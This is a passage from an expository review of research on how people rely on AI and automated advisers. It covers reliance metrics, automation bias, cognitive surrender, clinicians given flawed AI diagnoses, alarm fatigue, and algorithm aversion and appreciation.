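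| Switches in 65 cases at random | 65% | 35% | 53 |
| Always switches | 100% | 0% | 60 |
| Never switches | 0% | 100% | 40 |

The first two rows have the same amount of reliance but differ by 12 correct doses. The nurse does better than chance because she can partly tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. Without that ability, she would do better to follow it every time. Relying on the chatbot the right amount is not enough. If she switched in exactly 60 cases, the number in which the chatbot is right, she could get anywhere from 20 to all 100 doses right, depending on which cases she chose.

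### Reading the two rates together

Neither rate means much without the other, since a person who ignores all advice has perfect self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how easily people can misread a single rate. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. The classifier was normally right 86 percent of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Some participants saw only the advice, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the classifier.

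Participants without the highlighting switched to right advice in 29.6 percent of cases and kept their own right answers against wrong advice in 71.9 percent. They therefore switched to wrong advice in 28.1 percent of cases, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9 percent as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice, but participants seem to have been reluctant to switch whatever the advice was.

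The highlighting raised correct reliance on the adviser to 38.9 percent, while correct self-reliance fell slightly, to 69.5 percent. The gap between how often participants accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice grew from about one and a half percentage points to about eight, which suggests that they could tell the two apart a little. Their average trust rating was 4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45 in the other group, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change.

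In other experiments, people's acceptance of right advice and of wrong advice rose or fell together. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people accept more right advice but also abandon more of their own right answers. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer to decide resisted wrong advice more often but also rejected more right advice. This is what one would expect if people had become more or less willing to follow advice in general, without getting better at judging it.

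A general increase in willingness to follow advice can look like better judgment. If an adviser is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the share of cases they handle correctly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But explanations did not have a measurably different effect on whether people followed right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart.

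### Comparing users with the best use of their information

The two rates judge each decision by how it turned out, which can be unfair. Suppose the chatbot is right about 95 percent of doses of a certain kind, the nurse is right about 70 percent, and nothing distinguishes the chatbot's errors from its correct answers. She should follow it every time, even though she will sometimes be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues accept that perfect scores on both rates are unlikely in practice, because nobody can detect random errors case by case. People can do better than always following the more accurate adviser only if some errors follow a pattern they can notice.

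*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The ideal decision-maker sees the question, the user's first answer and the advice, knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case, and chooses the one with the better expected result. Researchers can score results by money or harm as well as by correctness, so a tenfold overdose can count for more than a slight underdose.

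To apply this to the 100 disagreements, suppose the nurse works with premature babies. Sixty of the disagreements are about adults, and the chatbot is right in 48 of them. The other 40 are about premature babies, and it is right in only 12. If the nurse has no other useful information, her best policy is to follow the chatbot for adults and her own judgment for premature babies, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 correct doses.

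Guo and colleagues also ask how well an ideal person could do if they switched as often as the user. An ideal nurse who switched 65 times would follow the chatbot on all 60 adult doses and five baby doses. On those five she could expect 1.5 right answers instead of 3.5, so her expected total would be 74.

| Policy | Correct doses out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Always follow whichever is better overall (the baseline) | 60 |
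| What the nurse actually did | 65 |
| Best possible with her rate of switching | 74 |
| Best possible with her information (the benchmark) | 76 |

The nurse falls 11 doses short of the benchmark. She loses two of these by switching too often (reliance loss) and nine by switching in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 16 doses between the baseline and the benchmark, which gives 12.5 percent and about 56 percent. Telling her to trust the chatbot slightly less would therefore help very little.

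They found much the same pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than the ideal person would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

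The benchmark is hard to estimate when nearly every question is unique. Guo and colleagues' main calculation in effect lets the ideal person know how each question turned out, which makes real people look worse than they should. They reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar questions together, so the finding that discrimination mattered more is probably more reliable than any exact figure for the loss.

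They also use "overreliance" to mean following advice more often than the ideal person would, whereas it usually means following wrong advice. The nurse could reduce her switches to the ideal number, 60, and still follow plenty of wrong advice.

### Objections to calibration as a goal

Trust can match an adviser's average accuracy and still be too high or too low for every kind of question. A chatbot might get 98 percent of doses right for adults but only 62 percent for premature babies. A nurse who asks about both equally often and is 80 percent confident in every answer would be perfectly calibrated overall, but she would undertrust the chatbot about adults and overtrust it about babies, by 18 percentage points each. The average result of a hospital survey could hide errors in the same way, if half the staff trusted the chatbot too much and the other half too little.

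Making her trust more specific helps, but only up to a point. Adult doses also include easy and hard cases, and she could keep dividing them until each group contained a single question. The chatbot's capability would then just be whether this answer is right, and if she knew that, she would not need to calibrate anything. In practice, trust can only be as specific as the differences a user can recognise. Where the remaining errors look random, the best a user can hope for is an accurate estimate of the adviser's average reliability, which is still useful for deciding whether to follow the adviser at all.

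Users also have to infer a system's capability from results, descriptions or test scores, and the test questions may be quite unlike their own. Lee and See cite evidence that knowing about a system's capability can help. Pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft paths was not fully reliable divided their attention well between the predictions and the raw data. People will also rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance, presumably because they can allow for it.

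People without such knowledge need to find out whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a chatbot with a perfect record 67 percent of the time and one that had always been wrong 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, people followed the first chatbot 38 percent of the time and the second 48 percent, showing no sign of having learned which was better. A parent at home seldom gets clear feedback either. If a dose is somewhat too low, the child may stay feverish for longer, but the illness could explain that just as well.

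## Why do people follow advice that is wrong?

A parent asks a chatbot for a dose of paracetamol, is told double the correct amount, and measures it out from a bottle with the right dose printed on the label. Researchers have two main explanations for mistakes like this, complacency and automation bias. The parent may have become complacent, having compared the chatbot's figures with the label for weeks, found nothing wrong, and stopped checking. Or the parent may have shown automation bias by taking the chatbot's figure as the answer from the start and never thinking to check the label.

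### Complacency and automation bias

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines operators as complacent if they are supposed to monitor an automated system but check it less often than they should, and perform worse as a result. Complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable, and it affects experts as well as novices.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" for the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the output. Someone can show automation bias the first time they use a chatbot, before they have had a chance to become complacent about it.

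Both can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. The parent who gives a double dose makes an error of commission. It would be an error of omission if the chatbot gave the right dose but didn't mention that the child's cold remedy also contains paracetamol, and the parent therefore gave both.

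An error alone rarely shows why someone followed wrong advice. A parent who never looked at the label and one who looked and dismissed it give the same dose, so researchers have to record what people do before the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a study by Liu and colleagues that did this. The researchers planted plausible misinformation in a language model's answers and had 77 people use the model to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. The people who relied on it too much often skipped reading the task properly and pasted in whole paragraphs. Some of them hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it anyway, so inattention doesn't fully explain their mistakes, as they had apparently noticed that something might be wrong.

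### Why rare errors are hard to catch

People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites extensive research showing that the longer people keep watch, the worse they become at detecting infrequent, unpredictable signals. Operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours also tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. In one study, people detected more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but they still did worse than people doing the task by hand.

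Even a person who notices a discrepancy may have good reason to dismiss it. Suppose a nurse calculates 1,000 doses, gets 900 right, and compares her answers with those of a chatbot whose errors are unrelated to hers. If the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, she will be right and it wrong on about 180 doses, and the reverse will be true on about 80, so she should usually trust her own answer when they disagree. If the chatbot is right 99 percent of the time, those numbers become about 9 and 99. The mistake is then far more likely to be hers, and a nurse who has learned this will tend to assume so even on the nine occasions when she is right.

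As an adviser improves, its remaining errors become harder for a human checker to catch. A less reliable adviser is not necessarily safer, though. If a chatbot made 100 errors in 1,000 doses and the nurse caught 60, the remaining 40 would still do more damage than a chatbot that made only ten errors, even if she missed all ten.

### A simulated flight and a simulated fire

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether a computer that monitors the instruments and recommends actions reduces human error. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half with a computer aid and half with only the instruments. The aid was very reliable, but it sometimes failed to report an event that was visible on the instruments and sometimes recommended an action that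 the instruments showed to be wrong.

Aviation Today reported that students with the aid had far lower response rates than students relying solely on the instruments. *Automation*, a report from the same line of research, compared performance on the same events with and without an aid. People missed events because they had an aid that failed to mention them, not because they were generally careless. The aid modestly improved performance on events where it worked properly, but did considerable harm when it failed.

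The students could have avoided these errors by reading the instruments in front of them, so the experiment is good evidence of poor judgement. However, they were not pilots, and a simulated crash had no real consequences for them.

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes the best-known later experiment. A robot first guided each participant in an ordinary navigation task, and did so badly for half of them. Artificial smoke then filled the air, an alarm sounded, and the robot indicated a way out. All 26 participants followed it, including those it had guided badly minutes earlier.

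Computerworld's *People trusted robot an emergency even when it led them astray* reported that in one of the small follow-up tests, the robot directed people to a dark room with furniture piled up inside. Two people followed its directions, and two others stayed beside it instead of leaving by a fire exit. The only way the researchers found to stop people following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself, and even that did not work on everyone.

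Robinette told Computerworld that people seem to trust a robot with a task as long as it says it can do it. He also suggested that people look for an authority in an emergency, when they have little time to think. That would fit his other experiments, in which participants who were not in an emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But participants may also have guessed that there was no fire, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that the experiment required it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists some of these explanations. Someone who has agreed to take part in a robot study and sees a robot pointing somewhere could reasonably conclude that they are meant to go there. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the flight simulator study of what people do when they believe a mistake would hurt them.

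### What people infer from a fluent answer

People who use a chatbot often have nothing to check its answer against. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge an answer's accuracy from its wording. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. These are all old models now. The errors were the models' own, and the models got between 37 and 50 percent of the questions wrong.

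The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see. They used a statistic called AUC to measure how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Much of the information the models could have given about their reliability therefore did not reach the participants.

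Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. Someone who knew how well GPT-3.5 usually performed would have been too confident on this selection. The selection explains the low AUC less easily, because AUC doesn't depend on a person's overall level of confidence.

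In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to mean much. They were also markedly less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure".

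People who took the multiple-choice questions also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. The model was often wrong and participants were too confident in its answers, but it was still reasonable to use them, because following the model worked slightly better than departing from it.

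### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments using puzzles that most adults can solve if they think for a minute. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10, so the right answer is five cents. In three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people answered seven such puzzles, most of them with a chatbot (GPT-4o) available on the same screen. They were free to consult it or not, and to ignore its answers. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to a random half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short, confident explanation either way.

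In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot, which they consulted on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 92.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. Although half of the advice was false, their confidence in their answers averaged 77 percent, compared with 65 percent for people working alone.

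Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands part of a problem to a tool but keeps thinking about the problem. In their pooled data, participants who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2 percent of the time. They overruled it and answered correctly in 19.7 percent of cases, and overruled it but were still wrong in 7.1 percent.

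The figure of 79.8 percent exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway. A better measure is the drop in accuracy of about 14 points, from 45.8 percent for people working alone to 31.5 percent for people whose chatbot was wrong. That drop is across all puzzles, including those where people didn't open the chatbot. If the chatbot had an effect only when opened, there were about 27 fewer right answers for every 100 times that someone consulted it and it was wrong. This is a large effect, but about a third as large as the 79.8 percent figure.

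The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether participants would still surrender when they had a reason to be careful. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group overruled wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that participants answered correctly.

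| Participants | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Chatbot available, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | about 51 |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 49.6 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 63.3 |

In the first two rows, people did somewhat better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with no chatbot at all. The chatbot made no real difference only for people with rewards and feedback, who were better at the puzzles to begin with. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a better reasoner can be the best policy. Their participants had encountered ChatGPT before and were not told that this version had instructions to mislead them.

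This defence has limits. A person can check the bat-and-ball answer in seconds by adding two numbers, and people who had just learned that the chatbot had misled them still followed more than half of its wrong answers. They had only about six puzzles in which to learn that it was misleading them. Because the rewards and feedback were given together, the experiment can't show whether the people who improved were trying harder or had learned to doubt the chatbot.

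### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors are trained to recognise a bad diagnosis and often have a strong reason to. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. The researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases for half of the doctors, and gave the other half recommendations without errors.

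The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with sound advice scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was presumably nearer 28 points. About 70 percent of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

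The trial had no group working without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice. Doctors given a wrong diagnosis could have scored lower because it misled them, or because they did not see the correct one given to the other group. A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also planted errors in three of six cases, this time in advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In that trial, warnings about individual answers raised scores by 7.6 points, but every doctor again received AI advice.

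Wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to reach the right decision, while incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were without advice.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how much seeing an AI assistant's wrong diagnosis affected doctors' own diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, each with a difficult condition. The assistant listened to every consultation and proposed diagnoses, but the doctors couldn't see its proposals in a randomly selected group of consultations. The assistant made its own errors; the researchers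 didn't plant them. When its leading diagnosis was wrong and the doctor could see it, the doctor put the same diagnosis first in 55.8 percent of cases, after adjustment, compared with 38.8 percent when the doctor couldn't see it.

Doctors would have made most of the mistakes that matched the assistant's wrong advice even without seeing it, presumably because the same symptoms misled both doctor and machine. Without the hidden proposals for comparison, the study would have reported that doctors followed wrong advice more than half the time. The remaining 17 percentage points are the best estimate of deference, but with so few consultations they could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, interval 0.89 to 5.19). Over all the consultations, the assistant raised the share in which doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three from 62.3 to 74.6 percent. One of the study's authors is affiliated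 with the company that makes the assistant.

### Testing the explanations

Steyvers and colleagues found that long answers make people more confident, but length alone does not seem to make people follow wrong advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from descriptions and scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis, including any errors it made, in one of three formats. The standard output averaged 63 words and offered little or no explanation. Another format explained the model's reasoning step by step in about 189 words, and the third ranked five possible diagnoses in about 209 words.

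When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the short answer 30.6 percent of the time, the long reasoning 30.4 percent, and the top item on the ranked list 80 percent. Those who saw the reasoning were the most accurate overall, 12.2 points ahead of those working alone. Perhaps they could find the faulty step in an argument, while a ranked list gave the impression that someone had considered the alternatives. This is only a guess, because GPT-4 made between four and seven errors per format, and not always on the same cases. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study mostly lacked the knowledge to find a faulty step, which may be why the extra text only reassured them.

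There is better evidence that a confident tone affects what people believe than that it affects what they do. Steyvers and colleagues showed that expressions of doubt lower people's confidence in an answer. When they looked only at cases where the tone matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at estimating how likely an answer was to be right, but their own answers were no more accurate. People could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one. Shaw and Nave's chatbot always sounded confident, so their experiments cannot show how much its tone contributed to people following its advice.

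None of these studies varied how human the adviser seemed. Overreliance doesn't require a human-like manner, since students deferred to a flight computer in 1999, but such a manner may still increase it.

The popular explanation that people follow wrong advice because they are short of time has weak support. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that earlier research conflicts and that the effect may depend on the task. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, some had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no limit. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3 percent of the time with the limit and 74.6 percent without it, though they got more puzzles wrong under time pressure. In the pooled data, people under time pressure rejected wrong advice and found the right answer in 6.2 percent of cases, about 12 points lower than without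 it. Most of that drop came from people who rejected the advice but then failed to find the right answer. Time pressure seems to have impaired people's reasoning more than it increased their reliance on the chatbot.

The effort of correcting an answer probably matters more. The International AI Safety Report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI favourably. The review of medical education likewise reports that people defer more when an output is hard to verify.

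Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Believing that one is knowledgeable may give no protection. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not measurably better at judging the model's answers on it.

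In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who scored higher on general trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. Those who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer. But *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found no link between doctors' trust in AI and whether they followed its wrong advice. An AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug, and most of the doctors gave those patients more doses, whatever they thought of AI in general or of this system's reliability. They also judged that the drug worked better for those patients. The wrong classification affected which treatment the doctors gave, and therefore the evidence they later had for judging whether the classification was right.

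### When following a wrong answer was a reasonable bet

Suppose an adviser is wrong with probability *p*, a check would catch an error with probability *d*, an uncaught error does harm *L*, and the check costs *c* in time and trouble. Checking is worth it if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

A person who skips a check that fails this test has made no error of judgement, even when the answer is wrong. The relevant *p* is the one the person had reason to believe beforehand. Researchers who plant errors in half of an adviser's answers raise *p* far above anything users have encountered, usually without telling them. They then count it as a failure when users behave as they would outside the laboratory.

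In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions the radiologists saw were all correct. Someone who began with no idea of the system's accuracy could then reasonably expect the next suggestion to be right about nine times in ten. In fact, 30 percent of the suggestions that followed were wrong. But the radiologists also had the mammogram in front of them and rated mammograms for a living. If the image clearly pointed to another rating, the system's good record was a poor reason to ignore the image. We can't tell from the published accuracy figures which radiologists saw the conflict and gave way, and which found the image ambiguous and sensibly let the suggestion decide.

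The flight simulator experiment comes closest to showing a real failure of judgement, because the instruments were reliable and easy to read. The puzzles are weaker evidence because, although the arithmetic was checkable, some participants may not have known how to check it. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, most people had no independent way to check the answers, so it was reasonable to defer to the model.

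Each of the better study designs rules out a different explanation, other than poor judgement, for why people follow wrong advice. An unaided group shows how many errors people would have made anyway, and Cusacovich and colleagues' hidden proposals show how many of those would have matched the machine's. Their study and Spitzer and colleagues' also left the adviser's natural errors in place, which keeps the error rate close to what users might meet in practice. Telling participants the adviser's true record would let researchers say what a reasonable person should have expected, and logging what participants looked at would help to distinguish neglect from deference. An experiment that did all of this, and gave people a quick and conclusive way to check each answer, could identify failures of judgement fairly directly, but none of these studies combines all of these features.

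The parent with the bottle has such a check. Reading the label takes perhaps half a minute and would catch almost any wrong dose. If the chatbot is wrong once in 1,000 doses, a parent who always reads the label spends over eight hours reading for each error caught. That would be absurd for a cake recipe, but when a medicine can damage a child's liver, skipping the label is a bad decision even the 999 times the chatbot is right.

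## Why do people reject advice that would help them?

For months, a chatbot has ended every medical answer it gives a parent with a warning, and none of the warnings has mattered. Then it correctly warns the parent that their child's cold remedy already contains paracetamol, so the child should not have a separate dose. The parent skips this warning too and gives both medicines. Parasuraman and Riley would call this disuse, because the parent neglected advice that would have improved the result.

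### False alarms and rare faults

A good alarm can be wrong almost every time it sounds. Suppose an alarm catches 99 percent of the faults in a machine and sounds in only 1 percent of normal cases, and that one case in 1,000 has a fault. In 100,000 cases, this happens:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
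| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 warnings are real, or about 9 percent. In general, if *b* is the share of cases with a fault (the base rate), *h* the share of faults that the alarm catches, and *f* the share of normal cases in which it sounds, then

share of warnings that are real = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When faults are this rare, the share of warnings that are correct depends far more on the false-alarm rate, *f*, than on the hit rate, *h*. If the alarm caught every fault, still only 9.1 percent of its warnings would be correct, but lowering *f* to 0.1 percent would make about half of them correct.

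An operator who has answered ten false alarms in a row may dismiss a useful alarm as useless. A warning from this alarm raises the estimated chance of a fault from 0.1 percent to 9 percent, and silence lowers it to about one in 99,000. If a check takes a minute and a fault could wreck the machine, the operator should check every time, even though ten checks in eleven will find nothing. If each check means stopping production for an hour, ignoring some warnings may be sensible.

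Hospitals have this problem on a large scale. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* explains that designers made medical alarms very sensitive because they wanted high performance and feared legal liability. Between 80 and 99 percent of the alarms are false, which trains staff to ignore them. Staff also silence alarms, switch them off or respond slowly, according to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*. Researchers call this alarm fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* notes that the term has no agreed definition and that poor design and confusion about what triggered an alarm also contribute to it. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but the alarm then sounds later in a patient's decline.

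Machine learning doesn't remove the difficulty. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated a system that warns staff before a treatment if a patient's symptoms are likely to get worse. Nausea worsened in 9.2 percent of cases, and the system caught about a third of them. Its nausea warnings were right 28.5 percent of the time, which is three times better than guessing, but most were still false. The system also covered eight other symptoms. If it warned about each symptom before 10 percent of treatments, staff would see at least one warning before 35.7 percent. Applying one risk threshold to every symptom could bring the overall figure down to 10 percent, but the system would then never warn about nausea or anxiety.

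People do not always stop responding when many alarms are false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently watching the traffic themselves. A nurse who hears an alarm from another room cannot see the patient, and the hospital alarms were also false far more often. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West African airspace, warns that controllers might still start to ignore alerts if frequent false ones sound the same as other alarms.

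### What people do after seeing an adviser err

Errors other than false alarms also put people off. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. Students with little experience of the aid expected it to be reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

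The explanation of the aid's errors raised both trust and reliance, even when the aid's performance did not justify them. Someone who learns that an aid mistakes shadows for people can look more carefully at shadows and accept the aid's other answers. But they may just forgive the errors more easily, and then they go from relying on the aid too little to relying on it too much.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked whether people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. In their first study, 361 people and a statistical model predicted how well business students had done on their course, using details from the students' applications. Some participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their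 own predictions or the model's in the next round, at a dollar for each of the ten that came close enough.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own predictions. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked American states by number of air passengers, a task on which participants' error was nearly twice the model's. The pattern also appeared when participants chose between the model and another person.

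It was reasonable to lose some confidence in the model. The researchers had described it as sophisticated, but fewer than two in ten of its predictions came close enough. Participants who saw only the model's results also had no comparable evidence about their own performance. The best evidence of a mistake therefore comes from the group that saw both sets of results. Across the five studies, 83 percent of this group saw the model do better, yet the group was less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at people who had seen the model do better, this remained true in three of four studies. In the fourth, the difference could have been due to chance.

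### Why other experiments found the opposite

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were advised that it was 163 pounds, and guessed again. He weighed 164. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

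On average, people moved 0.45 of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 0.30 of the way when they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and moved by the average amount would change the guess to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. People also preferred the algorithm when predicting hit songs and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

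The two sets of findings are compatible, mainly because Logg and colleagues' participants, like someone opening a chatbot for the first time, had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups hadn't seen the model err either, and they preferred it to human judgment or were indifferent. The participants who had seen it err are more like someone a chatbot has just misled.

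People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the air passenger task with 403 people who had seen no results. Of these, 88 percent chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66 percent chose it over their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgment. The experiments also measured reliance differently. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one source and give up the other, whereas people in the weight-guessing experiment could move their estimates partway toward the advice.

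People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as one person's guess and the algorithm's as based on 314 people's guesses. The most accurate policy is roughly to average one's own guess with another individual's (a weight of 0.5 on the advice) but to adopt the average of 314 people's guesses outright (a weight of 1). Participants gave the individual's advice a weight of about 0.25 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they fell further short of the most accurate weight with the algorithm.

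### Later experiments and meta-analyses

An experiment with generative AI suggests that people can react too little to errors as well as too much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool, each of which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. If the tool kept the same success rate, each chance was worth an average of 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so they fell by only 6 cents while the value of a chance fell by 20.

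People used the tool less when it made more errors, but their use fell by much less than the tool's value did, and they undervalued it most when it was best. Caution may partly explain why they underused it, since participants had to write their own instructions to the tool and could lose money. Anthis and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so their study can't show whether people would have been more lenient with a person.

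They had also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. In their review, Everett and colleagues cite earlier evidence that trust falls faster when an algorithm fails at something that seems easy. In this study, average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

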